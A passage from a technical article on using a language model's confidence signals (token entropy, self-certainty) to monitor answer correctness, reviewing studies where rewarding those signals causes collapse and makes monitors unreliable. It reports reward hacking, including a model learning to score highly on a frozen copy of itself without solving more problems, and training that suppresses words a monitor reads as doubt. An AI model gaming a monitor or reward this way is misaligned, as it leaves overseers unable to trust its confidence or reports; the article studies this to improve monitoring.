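- The signal may track something other than confidence in the answer. DeepConf's lowest-window score, for example, did no better than chance once Mallappa removed the effect of chain length.
- The monitor may read the signal at the wrong time. On the Python question, a probe's confidence in the wrong answer reached 90% before DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself.
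- The signal may stop working for a new model, prompt or task. Mean token entropy separated right from wrong answers in three reasoning models, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.
- Training may change what the signal means. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for being certain, and its certainty kept rising while its accuracy in mathematics fell from 73% to zero.

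Training can ruin a signal that passed every earlier test, and several research groups have studied how this happens.

### Rewarding a model for certainty

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, a training method that needs no reference answers. The model writes five responses to each question, and the reward for each response is the negative of its mean token entropy. Training then raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the average for their question.

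The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, after training with different rewards. AMC is a high school mathematics competition.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Correct answer format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
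| Agreement with the majority answer | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Low token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Random rewards helped about as much as rewards for the right format, so some of RENT's gain probably doesn't come from confidence. On AIME, RENT still scored 11 points higher than random rewards, although that is only three or four of the 30 problems.

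On every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, without their answers. This suits the paper's aim of adapting a model to the questions at hand, but it gives little evidence of how well the method works on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT added 11 points for Mistral 7B and at most 1.1 for the other five models. Rewarding only the format did slightly better than RENT for three of the six models.

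Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards a related quantity called self-certainty. At each position, it measures how far the next-token distribution is from a uniform one:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big).$$

The method averages this over the response. Entropy weights each token by its probability, but self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mainly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. The two measures can therefore disagree about which distribution is more certain. For example, in a four-word vocabulary, (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) is more certain than (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001) by entropy, at 0.85 bits compared with 1.00. But the second distribution has much higher self-certainty, at 5.1 bits compared with 1.3, even though its two most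 probable words are equally likely.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with Intuitor raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% reached by rewarding correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct answers in mathematics lowered it to 8.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it gets a high reward even though it doesn't answer the question. When the larger Qwen2.5-3B was trained with the entropy reward, its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with Intuitor and then declined steadily. RENT may have avoided this collapse partly because it started from instruction-tuned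 models.

### Longer training

Intuitor was stable in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but not in those by Lu and colleagues. They trained three models with it, and all three improved at first and then got worse. These are two points from the run with Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training step | Accuracy on MATH | Self-certainty | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73.4% | 55.0 | 0.096 |
| 80 | 0.0% | 61.5 | 0.028 |

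Monitoring only the last two columns would have suggested an improvement. In one example, the model had to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284) and then do the same for the result. The best checkpoint solved the problem. The final checkpoint left out the divisor 142 and got the sum wrong, but its self-certainty was 101.6, higher than the best checkpoint's 93.7.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five rewards based only on a model's own outputs. Performance rose and then fell in nearly all the settings tested, and even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response, which falls with length, made responses too short, while rewarding low average entropy made them repetitive. Performance deteriorated most slowly when the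 reward was self-certainty or agreement with the majority answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that most of their models began to get worse after about 20 training steps, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. They attribute the early gains mainly to better instruction-following. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer during training, so the reward changed the text that a monitor would check for signs of doubt.

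Rewarding high entropy has problems too. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models to write summaries and added a bonus for entropy. A model can increase total entropy just by writing more, so they divided the bonus by length. In many runs, the model still learned to get higher scores from the reward model without writing better summaries. Entropy rose in those runs and fell in the stable ones.

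### Why a rewarded signal is weaker evidence

He and colleagues analyze the reward for agreeing with the majority answer. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's current probabilities. If the leading answer has probability $p$, the best possible update under this reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

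With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds, though real training moves only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so "Sydney" would rise just as fast as "Canberra".

This explains how such a reward can improve accuracy without adding knowledge. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and this is its most common answer, training can raise that to nearly 100%. If its most common answer is wrong, training makes it more consistently wrong. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for high token log-probability. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was right.

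The effect on a monitor follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that before training, half of all answers are right, and 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers have a high confidence score. An answer with a high score is then right 80% of the time. Suppose that after training, accuracy has improved to 60%, but 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones score high. An answer with a high score is now right only 61% of the time, so the score is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though both confidence and accuracy went up.

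A signal can still rank answers after training has rewarded it. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 most clearly in the model trained with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. That model also had higher self-certainty overall, so a threshold chosen before training would have let more wrong answers through, even though the ranking had improved. Longer training might have undone that improvement, given the collapses that Lu and colleagues observed.

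Zhao and colleagues also tested a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to get higher scores from the copy without solving more problems, and its accuracy collapsed. The same could happen with a monitor if developers set it up once and then use its readings to train the model.

Ordinary training on correct answers puts less direct pressure on the signal, though it often reduces token entropy, as in the entropy collapse described earlier. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that failed responses still had higher token entropy than successful ones. So a signal can remain useful after its scale changes, as long as someone resets the threshold.

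### What these studies show about calibration

RENT's results don't establish that the model is well calibrated. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that it is "well-calibrated overall" because average confidence and accuracy rose together during training. But they don't report calibration error, and confidence can rise faster than accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 76% to 82% while mean confidence rises from 80% to 99%, overconfidence grows from 4 to 17 percentage points. Intuitor's comparison of right and wrong answers measures discrimination, not calibration.

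van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, did measure calibration. Their method has a model write ten responses to each question and ranks them by the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the answer. The model then trains on these rankings, either through a separate reward model (PPO) or directly (DPO). The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and ARC Easy is a set of school science questions.

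| Model and test | Before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |

The large improvement on ARC Easy came mostly from reducing underconfidence. Gemma was right on 97% of these questions before training, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of the 16 points. A reward for confidence reduces underconfidence, but it would make an overconfident model worse unless its accuracy also rose.

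These results show that the effect of rewarding confidence on calibration depends on where the model started and how it was trained, so calibration figures from before such training no longer apply.

### The case for choosing in advance

Testing many signals and using whichever works carries a different risk, because useless signals can look impressive by chance. Suppose researchers test nine useless signals on 100 answers, half of them right. Each signal has an expected AUROC of 0.50. But if the signals' errors are independent, the best of the nine will average about 0.59, and there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% significance level.

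Prabhudesai and colleagues compared nine ways to select the tokens for the entropy calculation, including the first part of the response, the last part, the final answer and everything after an equals sign. Entropy near the end of the response correlated most strongly with accuracy, while entropy over the final answer's tokens correlated weakly. This suggests where to look, but confirming it would require testing on new questions.

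Choosing the measure beforehand also makes results comparable. If one team reports mean entropy and another reports the best of 20 measures, the difference between their figures may come only from the second team's search.

Most importantly, we can state an error rate for a rule that is fixed in advance. If a monitor flags 20 of 200 correct answers in a fresh sample, its false alarm rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. That interval is not valid if someone chose the signal or threshold using those same 200 answers.

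A team can fix one primary signal for decisions and stated error rates and still record others for exploration. If an exploratory signal looks better, the team can test it on new answers before making it the primary signal. Until then, it shouldn't trigger alarms that count toward the stated rate, because two signals that each flag 5% of correct answers could together flag up to 10%.

### Practical remedies

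Combining different signals helps when they miss different errors, but adding more helps only up to a point. Suppose 30 of 100 wrong answers look certain by every available measure, and each signal independently catches 80% of the other 70. One signal misses 44 errors, and two together still miss about 33. Catching the 30 confident errors requires a check that doesn't rely on the model's own probabilities, such as running its code or checking a fact against a source.

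**Testing on fresh labeled answers** after every change of model or prompt is probably the most useful remedy, because it can detect all four kinds of failure. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes building this test into training by requiring that the expected calibration error on held-out questions not exceed the original model's by more than a set amount. But checking calibration error alone isn't enough. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning reduced this error from 46.9 to 25.5 points on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

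*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives another reason to check both. Only 5.7% of steps succeeded, and training an agent to state calibrated confidence lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. According to the paper, much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. AUROC early in a task also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which is better evidence that the agent could tell which attempts would succeed.

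**Comparing a signal with length and difficulty** takes almost no work. As in Mallappa's audit, a team can use right and wrong answers to the same question to check whether the signal adds any information about correctness beyond what length provides.

**A signal kept out of training** remains useful as evidence only if it differs enough from the rewarded signal. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewards for self-certainty, low token entropy and high log-probability all reduce the model's entropy. Holding out token entropy while rewarding self-certainty would therefore provide little protection. A check against known answers is much more independent. A held-out signal also loses value if developers repeatedly use it to choose which trained model to keep.

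**Recording the raw distributions** lets researchers calculate other measures later. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a 4,000-token response takes 800 megabytes. Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens at each position takes less than one megabyte. That is usually enough for a good estimate of token entropy but not for self-certainty, which depends on the whole vocabulary. Researchers also need to record the exact prompt, model version and sampling settings. Forcing an answer or drawing new samples still requires access to the same model.

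### What providers make available

For users of commercial models, the provider may decide which signals are possible:

| What the user can access | Signals available |
|---|---|
| Final text only | Agreement between samples, verbalized confidence |
| Probabilities of the top tokens in the final text | The above, plus answer-token probability and approximate entropy |
| The full reasoning, and the ability to continue from any point in it | The above, plus forced answers and resampling |
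| The model's weights | All of the above, plus full token entropy, self-certainty and probes |

Access to token probabilities has been unreliable. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service could return logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, that requests for logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to return an error. Another developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that logprobs were available from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

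OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer could get token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, and lost them when also requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the same kind of request worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. These are individual reports, and providers may have changed the behavior since, so a team needs to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

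Probabilities obtained by turning reasoning off describe the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may differ from the one users receive. If a provider hides the reasoning but shows probabilities for the final answer, those probabilities are usually saturated, so agreement between several complete responses is often a better measure of confidence, though it takes more compute.

Providers also replace models quickly. OpenAI set August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for the chat versions of both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. Even when token probabilities remain available, a threshold fitted to one of those models must be rechecked on its successor. Methods that edit earlier text and rerun the model also need rechecking, since OpenAI's notes on GPT-6.2 describe a change in how the service preserves reasoning after such an edit.
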